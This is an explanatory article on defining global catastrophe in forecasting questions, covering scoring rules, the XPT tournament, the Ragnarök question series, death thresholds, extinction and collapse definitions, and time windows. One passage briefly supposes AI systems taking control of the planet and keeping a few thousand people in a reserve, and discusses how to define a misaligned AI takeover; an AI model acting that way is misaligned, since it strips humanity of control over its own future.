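# Defining and attributing civilizational catastrophe in forecasting questions

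## What a catastrophe forecasting question has to specify

A forecasting question describes a possible future event precisely enough that people can estimate its probability now and check later whether it happened. Most such questions concern elections, prices or conflicts over the next year or two. Some concern a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic, a failure of artificial intelligence (AI) or another disaster that kills a sizeable share of humanity. Officials who decide how much to spend against these dangers rely on such probabilities, even if they don't write them down.

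In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. The experts would have been answering a different question if the threshold had been 1% or the period fifty years.

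### Headline, fine print and score

The headline of a question is the one-sentence version that people see in lists and news stories. The resolution criteria are the written rules for which facts make the answer yes or no, and the fine print is the detailed part of those rules. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing AI forecasters, prompts them to look in the criteria for the exact event, the source of the measurement and the date of resolution, and warns them that a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero, however good the reasoning.

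Human forecasters make the same mistake. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, gave an example in a seminar, *Edge Master Class 2015*. The question was whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters read it as "Did Israel kill Arafat?", found the suggestion offensive and answered no. The best forecasters noticed that polonium could have reached the body by several routes, and gave a higher probability that the teams would find it, which they did.

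When the event happens or the deadline passes, a resolver (a person, a panel or some mechanism) applies the criteria and declares the answer. Forecasts are then scored, often with the Brier score. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome set at 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no.

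Squaring the error means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*. The expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

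Properness does not help much with rare events, though. If two people give a catastrophe probabilities of 1% and 0.1% and it does not happen, their Brier penalties are 0.0001 and 0.000001, which are too close to tell the forecasters apart. Under the logarithmic rule, which is also proper, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This rule separates the two more sharply if the catastrophe happens, with penalties of about 4.6 and 6.9, and it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who said 0%. Tetlock compares the harshest rules to capital punishment for people who claim certainty and turn out wrong.

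Annulling a question means closing it without an answer, so that no forecast on it is scored. A resolver may annul a question because its criteria cannot settle what happened, or because it was conditional and the condition never came true. The possibility of annulment changes what a sensible forecaster should say beforehand. If a forecaster gives a catastrophe an 8% chance, but expects the resolver to annul the question in half the cases where one occurs because events are too muddled to classify, that leaves a 4% chance of a clean yes and a 92% chance of a clean no. The forecast with the best expected score is then 4/96, or about 4.2%, roughly half the probability the forecaster believes.

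### The clairvoyance test

Loose wording lets forecasters avoid being proved wrong. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, depending on the context, and that forecasters whose predictions appear to have failed often say that the event nearly happened or that it will still happen. A forecast with a deadline and a probability leaves much less room for such evasion, provided it describes the event clearly.

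Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to check whether a question is specific enough. Ronald Howard, who helped to found the field, imagined a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and instrument but has no judgement. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any of the words mean. "Will the thermometer at Heathrow pass 35 °C on any day next July?" passes, or very nearly, but "Will next summer be hot?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as hot.

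A clairvoyant who knew every detail of the future might still be unable to answer "Will civilization collapse by 2100?", because the question doesn't say what counts as collapse. In one such future, the world's population falls from 10 billion to 8.7 billion between 2061 and 2074. War causes some of the loss, an epidemic causes more, and a long slump in births causes the rest. Several large states break up and electricity becomes unreliable across two continents, but hospitals, universities and stock exchanges stay open elsewhere.

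A forecasting question first has to define the outcome. "Civilization" might refer to people, governments, industry or accumulated knowledge, and these fare very differently in this future. If population is the measure, the question also needs a threshold, because the headline doesn't specify whether a loss of 13% is enough. (Both question sets described below use 10%.) It also has to specify the period over which the loss is measured, since a deadline of 2100 doesn't limit how slowly the loss may build up. Here the loss took thirteen years, at about 1% a year, so the population may not have fallen by 10% in any five-year period.

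The headline also does not specify a cause. A reader cannot tell whether people who chose to have fewer children contributed to a "collapse" in the same sense as the war did, and an official cannot use the answer to judge how much of the danger comes from war.

The headline also doesn't say who will resolve the question. A clairvoyant wouldn't need a resolver, but in practice someone with incomplete records will have to decide the answer, possibly in a country that has just lost its statistical office.

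The XPT's question on nuclear weapons fills all five gaps. Forecasters estimated the chance that incidents involving nuclear weapons would, within five years, cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. In the detailed terms, the organisers counted deaths from a nuclear winter, adopted a but-for test for causation, required the five years to begin no earlier than 15 June 2022 and to end before the deadline, and left disputes to a panel of experts.

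A question must pass this test, but as that last provision shows, passing is not enough. "Will a panel of experts declare that civilization has collapsed?" passes because a clairvoyant can look up the panel's verdict, yet the forecaster has almost no idea what the panel will be looking for.

### The Ragnarök series and the XPT

Two sets of real questions supply most of the examples in this subject. The older is the Ragnarök series, named after the end of the world in Norse myth. Tamay Besiroglu wrote it for Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts and see the crowd's combined estimate. *Ragnarök Question Series* (Besiroglu, 2018), the background text, covers nuclear war, pandemics, climate disasters, AI and nanotechnology, and indirect approaches such as the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilizations. Besiroglu, whom the site lists only as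 Tamay, opened the lead question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), on 11 October 2018. It closes on 1 January 2100 and had 413 forecasters by late 2025.

The series has three layers:

- The lead question is about a fall of at least 10% in any period of five years, whatever the cause.
- A set of conditional questions starts from the assumption that such a catastrophe occurs, and is about whether it will be due to nuclear war, AI, biotechnology, climate change or geoengineering, nanotechnology, a natural pandemic or something else.
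- Further conditional questions take a catastrophe of a given kind and are about whether it will reduce the population by 95% or more.

A reader can multiply down the layers. The chance of near extinction from AI, for instance, is

P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe) × P(a fall of 95%, given an AI catastrophe).

The product is only as reliable as its least reliable layer. The 95% question for AI, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), had 304 forecasters by late 2025, and the one for climate disaster had 194. A version for "other risk", Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021), had 34. The product therefore combines the opinions of different groups, one of them small. If no catastrophe occurs, both conditional layers lapse and nobody learns whether those forecasts were accurate.

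The scheduled resolution dates are also slightly inconsistent. The series allows 25 years for a fall of 95%, and the "other risk" version fits this because it is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2124. The AI version is scheduled to resolve in June 2101, which is too early to cover the full 25 years for a decline that began in the 2090s.

The XPT had a different origin, which Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, described in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published a table of his personal estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice*, the COVID-19 pandemic had made such risks vivid, and Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of informed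 people thought about them.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk, and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's entry in a contest that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters in teams of their own.

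XPT participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had concluded. They explained their forecasts at every stage, writing about five million words in total. The core questions covered both catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and participants also answered a selection of shorter-range questions on topics such as AI progress. The organisers put questions about engineered pathogens in a separate survey, not the main tournament, because they feared spreading dangerous ideas.

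Most of the XPT questions on cause were unconditional, unlike the Ragnarök ones. If no nuclear catastrophe happens by 2100, the nuclear question resolves no, and every forecast on it is scored.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team spent "probably six months" on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. The tournament's definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was three pages long. The team hoped that people who started from the same definition might come to agree, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other. Since both sides used the same definition, their disagreement is hard to attribute to vocabulary.

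### Rigour and relevance

A question can pass the clairvoyance test and name a good resolver but still be of little use. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, written shortly before the XPT, call this the trade-off between rigour and relevance. It is easy to settle whether an AI system passes a certain benchmark by next year, but the result may have little to do with humanity's survival. A question about whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is plainly relevant, but the answer arrives too late to guide policy. They recommend a portfolio of both kinds of question, with two devices to connect them.

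One device is to look for early signs that do bear on the distant outcome. Forecasters build a tree in which near-term events lead towards the final one, and rate each near-term event *A* by how much it would change the forecast of the final event *X*:

Evidence ratio = |mean *p*(*X* given *A*) − mean *p*(*X* given not-*A*)| ÷ (ε + average spread of forecasts within the two branches).

The ratio is high when learning about *A* would change people's forecasts a lot and bring them closer to agreement. The small constant ε keeps the denominator above zero. The paper's example of a worthless branch is whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series. That question resolves unambiguously, but forecasts of catastrophe given a win and given a loss differ only by noise.

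The other device is reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Forecasters get feedback within days, even on a question about 2100. The argument for the method is that if each team expects the other to think hard about the truth, it does best by doing the same. But two teams can share a mistake, and Karger and colleagues concede that agreement between teams doesn't guarantee that they are right. The XPT used the method for its questions beyond 2030.

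By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved (the total probably counts each deadline separately), on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that the correlations between accuracy on those questions and views on long-run risk were all close to zero. So far, then, a forecaster's good record on short-run questions gives little reason to prefer their view of long-run risk. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

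From May 2022 to October 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute also experimented with conditional trees on AI risk. In a related project, people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger said how their views would change if various events happened by 2030. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best single question would, in expectation, have closed only about 4% of the gap between the two groups. Better questions may exist, but the participants had each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject.

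The extreme case is existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes a world where people survive but never recover. Many who study these risks see that loss of potential as the thing to avoid and a death toll as a proxy for it. A question can define the loss in measurable terms. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute says that one of its later projects defined "unrecoverable collapse" as either world output below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or a population below one million, in each case beginning before 2100 and lasting continuously for at least a million years.

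The clairvoyant would have no difficulty with that. A human resolver could answer no in 2100 if neither condition had begun, or later if the world recovered, but could not answer yes for about a million years.

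## Choosing the outcome and the size threshold

Most catastrophe questions measure the outcome in deaths or survivors because both are numbers, even if the resolver can only estimate them. Thresholds range from a million deaths to fewer than 5,000 survivors worldwide, so a forecaster learns little about the threshold from the word "catastrophe" alone.

### Fixed counts and shares of humanity

In 2008 researchers at Oxford asked experts how likely various dangers were to kill a million people, kill a billion people or cause human extinction by 2100. The experts gave nuclear wars a 30% chance of killing a million people and nuclear terrorism a 15% chance. For a billion deaths the figures were 10% and 1%, and for extinction they were 1% and 0.03%. By these estimates, war was twice as likely as terrorism to kill a million people, ten times as likely to kill a billion and about 33 times as likely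 to cause extinction. An official dividing a budget between the two would have to decide which ratio matters.

A threshold of one million deaths is low on a global scale, since about 63 million people die in an ordinary year, or a million every six days. A threshold of one billion is high, but it becomes a smaller share of humanity as the population grows, falling from about 15% in 2008 to about 12% now.

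Other writers have put the threshold in between. The review *Extinction of the human species* says that "global catastrophic risk" has no single crisp definition. Its examples include a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and one of deaths among 10% of humanity, from the Global Challenges Foundation. COVID-19 passes the 10 million mark. According to a World Health Organization estimate in *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on states' duties to prevent biological catastrophes, the pandemic caused around fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That was about 0.2% of the world's people. Anyone who takes "global catastrophe" to mean something far worse than COVID-19 needs a higher threshold.

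*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a still lower threshold. In it, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on a five-level severity scale. The top level, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. A reader who assumed the XPT's definition of "catastrophe" would take the death threshold to be more than 800 times higher than it is.

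Definitions that can be met by either deaths or dollar losses also imply an exchange rate between the two. Bostrom and Ćirković's definition equates one death with $1 million of damage, and the AI scale equates it with $100,000. Hurricane Katrina caused roughly $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so a comparable loss from AI would count as catastrophic on the money criterion. Saeri and colleagues concede that their anchors may not be equivalent. For example, they say a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. In their summary of the levels, "severe" also stops at $10 billion, and a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

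The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines a global catastrophic risk, without using a number, as the risk of events consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. It defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction. The first definition may be adequate for a law that tells officials to assess dangers, since they can use their judgement, but it would not work for a forecasting question. Two people could agree on every fact about a disaster and still disagree about whether it had set civilization back significantly.

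A threshold set as a share of humanity scales with the population, unlike a fixed count. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper on the worst cases of climate change, uses thresholds of 10% and 25% and describes them as partly arbitrary. The 10% threshold is meant to mark a loss that has a precedent; the Black Death of the fourteenth century may have been that large. There is no deep reason to prefer 10% to 8% or 15%, but a question writer who uses it can compare the forecasts with earlier ones if the earlier questions counted the same thing.

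### Three readings of "10% in five years"

Size thresholds in forecasting questions have often been ambiguous. "10% in five years" could refer to all deaths in the period, only deaths caused by the disaster, or the fall in population.

The difference depends on ordinary births and deaths. *All countries*, a table from the French national institute for demographic studies (INED), gives a 2026 world population of 8,301 million, with 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people, or about 133 million births and 64 million deaths a year. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 132 million and 63 million for 2025. Both use United Nations data. In October 2026, the 2024 edition of the UN's projections was still the latest on the UN Population Division's list.

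Take a starting population *N* of 8,300 million. Over five years, with no disaster, there would be *B* = 660 million births and *D* = 315 million deaths. Let *X* be the number of extra deaths that the catastrophe causes. If births and ordinary deaths carry on as before, the three readings give:

| What counts | Condition for yes | Extra deaths needed | As a share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | *X* + *D* ≥ 0.1*N* | 515 million | 6.2% |
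| Attributed deaths | *X* ≥ 0.1*N* | 830 million | 10.0% |
| Net decline | *X* + *D* − *B* ≥ 0.1*N* | 1,175 million | 14.2% |

The highest figure is more than twice the lowest. A war and famine that killed 700 million people over five years would resolve the question yes under the first reading and no under the other two. A billion deaths would resolve it yes under every reading except net decline.

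The two main question sets fall on different rows. The XPT's nuclear question counts attributed deaths, and only among people alive at the start. The Ragnarök series counts net decline, since Besiroglu's definition measures how far the population falls "in any period of 5 years or less". Taken alone, the usual short description of the XPT's threshold, "the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years", would even allow the first reading.

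The words "or less" in Besiroglu's definition matter a good deal. If a war does all its killing in a week, the resolver can compare the population a week apart, when births have hardly had time to offset anything. For a catastrophe that kills at a steady rate for *t* years, with *t* no more than five, the net-decline threshold is

*X* = 830 + 69*t* million,

because births exceed ordinary deaths by 69 million a year. That gives about 830 million for the week-long war, 899 million for a disaster lasting a year and the full 1,175 million only for one that lasts five. A question that compared the population at fixed points five years apart would not make this allowance.

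Births would also fall in any disaster of this size, if only because the dead have no children. Let *b* be births over the five years as a fraction of the normal number. The third reading then becomes

*X* = 0.1*N* + *bB* − *D* = 515 + 660*b* million.

If births halve, the threshold for net decline drops from 1,175 million to 845 million. If births fall to about 48% of the normal number, they equal ordinary deaths, and the threshold is 830 million, the same as for attributed deaths. With no births at all, it would be 515 million, the same as under the all-deaths reading. But births could not stop on the first day. Even if nobody conceived after the disaster began, existing pregnancies would produce up to 99 million babies over the next nine months, and the threshold would be about 614 million.

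Net decline therefore treats a child who is never born as equal to a person who dies. Some writers may want that, since a world too frightened or too poor to have children is in trouble. But a question written this way shouldn't have a headline about killing 10% of humanity. (Falling fertility can also shrink a population slowly with no disaster at all, which is one reason for the time limit.)

The gaps between the readings will change as the world's population ages. Ritchie and Mathieu report that the UN expects annual deaths to rise until they overtake births. In a world of 10 billion people with 120 million births and 120 million deaths a year, the attributed-deaths and net-decline readings would both require a billion extra deaths. The all-deaths reading would require only 400 million, because ordinary mortality would account for the other 600 million. The all-deaths reading is therefore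 hard to defend for a question about 2100, since a smaller disaster would satisfy the same wording every decade.

Of the other two, attributed deaths are closer to what most people imagine when they hear that a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. Net decline is easier to check, since the resolver needs only two population estimates and doesn't have to determine causes of death. Either can work if the resolution criteria say which one is meant. They should also say whether deaths of children born during the period count. The XPT's wording excludes them, which would leave out about 17 million deaths in an ordinary five years at INED's figure of 25.9 infant deaths per 1,000 births.

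### Near extinction and extinction

A 95% loss would leave about 415 million people, roughly as many as lived in the late Middle Ages. Besiroglu called this "(near) extinction" and required the population to fall by at least 10% within five years and by at least 95% within 25 years. The 10% condition is almost redundant, because a population that falls by 95% in 25 years must fall by at least 45% in one or more of the five-year periods. Five equal falls would each leave 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%, of the people. The 10% condition can only make a difference if the five-year and 25-year periods must start on the same day.

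For extinction, the XPT used a threshold of fewer than 5,000 living people. A Metaculus question by lbiii (2024) on extinction from AI before 2100 uses the same threshold, and forecasters gave it a 2% chance. A threshold above zero is useful because nobody would be left to confirm a population of zero, and because a few hundred people on separate islands may be unable to sustain the species. The number is still a compromise, since the question would resolve yes if 4,000 people survived in one fertile valley and their descendants repopulated the planet, but no if 20,000 scattered people survived and their last descendant died a century later.

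A world with 415 million survivors has 83,000 times as many people as one with 5,000. The XPT and the Ragnarök series therefore cover very different outcomes, though journalists might call either one the end of humanity.

### Who counts as human

A threshold of 5,000 people also needs a definition of people. In a summary of the XPT's forecasts about humanity's future, Williams gives the one that the tournament used for its questions on the date of extinction and the number of future humans. A human is a biological creature that meets at least one of three conditions:

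- It descends from the humans of 2022 through a chain of live births.
- It could mate with the humans of 2022 and produce viable offspring.
- At least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 randomly selected biology professors from 2022 would identify it as *Homo*.

Under the first condition, a lineage could edit its genes for 10,000 years until nobody from 2022 would recognise the result, and its members would still count as human as long as each generation was born alive. The condition is less clear about beings grown in artificial wombs. The Metaculus definition that inspired the XPT's requires live births "from mothers", and it explicitly excludes genetically engineered beings of a different species that grow in artificial wombs. Under the XPT's version, whether such a being counts as human might depend on the professors' verdict, which even a clairvoyant could not look up if the panel never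 met.

Uploaded minds, meaning copies of people's minds that run on computers, don't meet the criteria because they aren't biological creatures. If everyone chose to upload during the 2080s and let the old body die, the number of biological humans would fall below 5,000 and the extinction question would resolve yes. It would resolve yes even if the copies were conscious, lived well, and considered uploading the best thing that ever happened, as they might. Because only biological humans count, it would also resolve yes if the copies were not conscious, which would be a disaster.

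Conversely, the extinction question would resolve no if AI systems took control of the planet and kept 6,000 people in a reserve, even though that would be a civilizational catastrophe.

One remedy is to add a condition about whether humans approved of what replaced them. In an exchange with Jhrosenberg about how to define an AI takeover, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested requiring that either nobody intended the AIs in control as successors, or somebody did but the AIs turned out to be importantly misaligned, so that the group that appointed them would later wish it had kept control or built better ones. This test deals with the happy uploads and the reserve, but Greenblatt called its complexity unfortunate, and the resolver would have to know what a group of people would think after the fact.

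The definition affects forecasts as well as answers. Williams reports that when XPT participants estimated the year of human extinction, they disagreed about, among other things, whether technological change would produce post-human beings.

People who live away from Earth are a smaller problem for questions that end in 2100. The median XPT expert gave a 12.5% chance of a life-sustaining colony in space by then, the median superforecaster gave 3%, and any colony would probably be small. But even a small colony could decide an extinction question, since 5,001 people on Mars would be enough for it to resolve "no" if everyone on Earth died. The Metaculus definition counts any living human whom the site's operators know of, anywhere in the observable universe. A criterion based on the UN's world population figures would miss people living off Earth and would record emigration from Earth as a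 fall in population.

### Why extinction is a poor stand-in

Many people who forecast extinction care about what would be lost, but extinction is a poor measure of that loss. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) starts with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and revises it step by step. Humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, so the extinction must be premature. *Homo sapiens* could also evolve into another species or be replaced by one with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling, which need not be a catastrophe. And people might flourish elsewhere after Earth became uninhabitable. The revised definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

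It still leaves out several futures that people who study these risks fear about as much. In one of Greaves's examples, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced technology never returns. In another, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world and most people live badly. In a third, climate change permanently reduces the number of people the planet can support without bringing extinction any nearer.

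People also disagree about whether early extinction would be bad, and how bad. It would be enormously bad if the value of the future is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives. That is much less clear on views that count only effects on particular people, or that put far more weight on preventing suffering than on creating happiness. A few writers think human extinction would be an improvement because other animals would gain so much from our absence. Someone who holds one of these views might still consider a worldwide dictatorship an existential catastrophe.

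Greaves therefore considers definitions in terms of value. Let *V* be the value of the future, *C* the event in question and *X* the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*E*(*V*) − *E*(*V* given *C*) > α × [*E*(*V*) − *E*(*V* given *X*)],

where *E* is the expected value and α is a large fraction, such as 50% or 90%. In words, the event must destroy a large part of what extinction would destroy.

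A definition based on expected value works well for a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. If a free future is worth 100 and a future under the dictatorship is worth nothing, the same as extinction, the takeover reduces expected value from nearly 100 to 1. Under a definition based on the best future still possible, the takeover would not count as a loss, because the free future could still happen. Greaves concludes that "loss of potential", the phrase Ord and Bostrom use, makes most sense as a loss of expected value.

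When used in a question, the formula above can classify the discovery of a catastrophe as the catastrophe itself. For example, if a dictatorship is already permanent but only its inner circle knows, the public's estimate of the future's value will collapse when the public finds out. Greaves prefers a version based only on what an event would cause, not on what it reveals. Under that version, the catastrophe is the takeover.

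Both versions are hard to resolve because they depend on an evaluator's probabilities and on a theory of what makes a future valuable. Two resolvers with complete records could therefore reach opposite answers.

### Loss of function without mass death

A society can also stop working before many people die, or without many people dying, and some definitions try to capture this directly. *For the Good of the Globe* quotes Schoch-Spana and colleagues, who define a global catastrophic biological risk as an event that leads to a sudden and exceptionally wide disaster "beyond the collective capability" of governments and private companies to control. Because this definition has no death count, it fits a pandemic in its first weeks, when few people have died but nobody can stop the spread. However, the resolver has to judge whether governments were unable to control the disaster or merely failed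 to.

Measures of output leave less to judgement. The XPT had a question on whether worldwide production of primary crops would fall by at least 70% in a three-year period. According to Williams, superforecasters and experts both put the chance at around 2–3% by 2050 and 6% by 2100, and a majority considered nuclear war the most likely cause. A 70% fall would almost certainly cause famine, so this measures a cause of mass death more than a separate outcome. Its advantage is that agricultural statistics might settle the question before anyone had a reliable count of the dead.

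Political measures are harder to set. The XPT also asked forecasters to predict the share of people living under autocratic rule, but that share was already about 71% in 2022, according to the count supplied with the question. A threshold such as 90% would capture the loss of many democracies but would not distinguish an ordinary autocracy from the permanent, miserable kind in Greaves's example.

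Well-being is another candidate. In a survey about the next thousand years, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) included two outcomes short of extinction: a 50% drop in population caused by misaligned AI, and human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI misalignment, accidents or misuse. Self-reported well-being could reveal a dystopia that has plenty of food and people, but it would be hard to trust if the regime in charge also conducted the survey.

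### Collapse and permanence

Jhrosenberg recounts that when the Forecasting Research Institute designed the same project, the team first wanted to stay close to Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. But after interviews with experts, it could not find satisfying resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or, especially, for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It settled on extinction or the million-year "unrecoverable collapse", whose limits are $1 trillion of annual output in 2022 dollars and one million people.

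Greaves describes the general approach of replacing the language of value with facts that one believes pick out the important cases. The result depends on the writer's beliefs about which cases are important. Of Greaves's three examples, the Institute's definition covers the first, a small population that never recovers, if that population is poor or small enough. It misses the other two, a prosperous dictatorship and a hotter planet that supports two billion people in reasonable comfort forever.

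World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so it would have to fall by 99% to reach the $1 trillion threshold. If bare subsistence is worth $800 a year per person, $1 trillion supports 1.25 billion people. A world of subsistence farmers would therefore count as collapsed if it had one billion people but not if it had two billion.

The definition is precise, but nobody could observe a collapse that lasts a million years. No institution has lasted even a hundredth of that time, and a society poor enough to qualify probably wouldn't have statisticians who could measure its output in 2022 dollars. The collapse must also be continuous, so a brief recovery could change the answer. If output rose to $1.1 trillion for a single year after 600,000 years of poverty, that period of collapse would no longer count.

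The period is so long because it stands in for "never". A shorter one would be easier to check but would count civilizations that later recover. No amount of evidence at the time can establish permanence, as Greaves's hidden dictatorship shows. People could live under it for generations and reasonably expect it to fall soon, although it never will. A resolver in 2100 could report that output and population had collapsed, but could only forecast whether the collapse was permanent.

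A writer can separate the two parts by asking one question about the observable fall and another about recovery within a stated period. Metaculus has a set of questions that does roughly this for a population below 400 million. One, which appears beside the question by lbiii, asks whether extinction will follow within 20 years if the population falls that far by 2100, and the forecast is 22%. The other, *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE*, assumes that extinction does not follow, and the forecast for recovery is 60.6%.

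Together, the two forecasts imply that after a "near extinction", a loss of about 95% of the population, humanity would go extinct within 20 years in 22% of cases, recover to five billion people by the year 3000 in 47% (0.78 × 0.606), and do neither in the remaining 31%. Only 44 people had made the first forecast and 31 the second, and nobody will be able to score the second for centuries.

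## Setting the time window

A question about losing 10% of humanity has three time limits. The loss window is the longest period over which losses can be added together to reach the threshold. The deadline is the last date on which losses count. The evidence date is when the resolver stops waiting for data and declares the answer.

The lead question of the Ragnarök series has a loss window of five years and a deadline of 1 January 2100. Tamay's question is scheduled to resolve on 2 January 2100, which leaves one day for evidence. Population figures take much longer. The 2024 edition of the UN's series has estimates only up to 2023 and projections after that. A resolver at the start of 2100 would probably have only a projection for 2099, made before anyone knew of a disaster that year. Metaculus can postpone the date, but the criteria would be better with a fixed cutoff for evidence, such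 as 2105, and a rule that later revisions would not change the answer.

### Rolling windows and slow declines

Let *P*(*t*) be the world's population at time *t*. Under a five-year rolling window, the question resolves yes if

*P*(*t* + 5) ≤ 0.9 × *P*(*t*) for some start date *t*.

The window is "rolling" because *t* can be any date. With fixed calendar blocks, such as 2050–2055 and 2055–2060, a disaster could escape by falling across a boundary. If the population fell by 12% at an even pace between mid-2052 and mid-2057, each block would contain only about half of the loss. A rolling window that opened in mid-2052 would contain all of it. (Besiroglu's definition also allows shorter periods, though the headline on Metaculus leaves out the words "or less".)

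The slowest steady decline that meets the rule has a yearly rate *r* such that

(1 − *r*)⁵ = 0.9, so *r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 2.1%.

A decline of 2% a year falls just short of the threshold, since it removes 9.6% of the population in five years. If it continued for 30 years, the world's population would fall by about 45%, from 8.3 billion to 4.5 billion, and the question would still resolve no. A war that killed 10% of humanity in a week would make it resolve yes, although at today's birth and death rates the population would recover in about thirteen years.

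The 30-year decline might be voluntary, or it might be the result of mass death. If births stayed at their present 16 per 1,000 people a year, deaths would have to run at about 36 per 1,000, nearly five times the present rate. That would mean more than five billion extra deaths over the 30 years. A question about net decline would resolve no throughout, but one about attributed deaths, like the XPT's, could resolve yes within the first five years if one cause were responsible, because the extra deaths in that time would equal about 13% of the starting population.

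Low fertility alone could not produce a yes any time soon. If all births stopped tomorrow, the population would fall by only about 3.8% in five years, because ordinary deaths remove just 0.77% of people a year. Over several generations it could. Suppose women have *f* children each on average, and 2.1 would keep the population level. Each generation is then *f*/2.1 times as large as the one before. With about 30 years between generations, and once the mix of ages has settled, the population falls by 10% every *w* years if

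*f* = 2.1 × 0.9^(30/*w*).

| Loss window | Steady yearly fall that just gives a yes | Long-run children per woman that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.1% | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 25 years | 0.4% | 1.9 |

The world's fertility rate is still about 2.2 children per woman, though South Korea's fell below 1 in 2018. For low fertility alone to trigger the five-year question by 2100, the whole world would probably have to approach South Korea's rate within a few decades and stay there. A population with many young adults keeps growing for a while even if each of them has few children. Low fertility could trigger a question with a 25-year window much more easily. Most rich countries are already below 1.9, so if the rest of the world joined them, a net-decline question with that window would eventually resolve yes without any disaster.

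Low fertility could also reduce the number of deaths needed for a real disaster to meet the threshold. If the world's population were already shrinking by 1% a year, it would fall by 4.9% over five years, and a disaster that killed roughly another 5% would be enough. In today's growing world, a disaster would have to kill about 14%.

### Disasters that straddle the deadline

The XPT's five-year period could not begin before 15 June 2022, which excludes deaths forecasters already knew about. The rule that the period must end before the resolution date has stranger effects.

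Suppose a question's resolution date is 1 January 2100 and a nuclear war breaks out on 1 January 2098. The war and the famine after it kill 5% of humanity in 2098, 4% in 2099, 3% in 2100 and 2% in 2101. That is 14% in four years, well within the loss window, but only 9% die before the resolution date, so the question resolves no. If the war had started a year earlier, 12% would have died before that date and the question would have resolved yes.

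The five-year period can start while the world is still at peace, so the war can begin less than five years before the deadline. The period must still last a full five years, so the latest one that qualifies starts at the end of 2094. In the version where the war begins in 2097, famine would kill many children who were under two at the outbreak, but their deaths would not count because the XPT counted only people alive at the start of the period.

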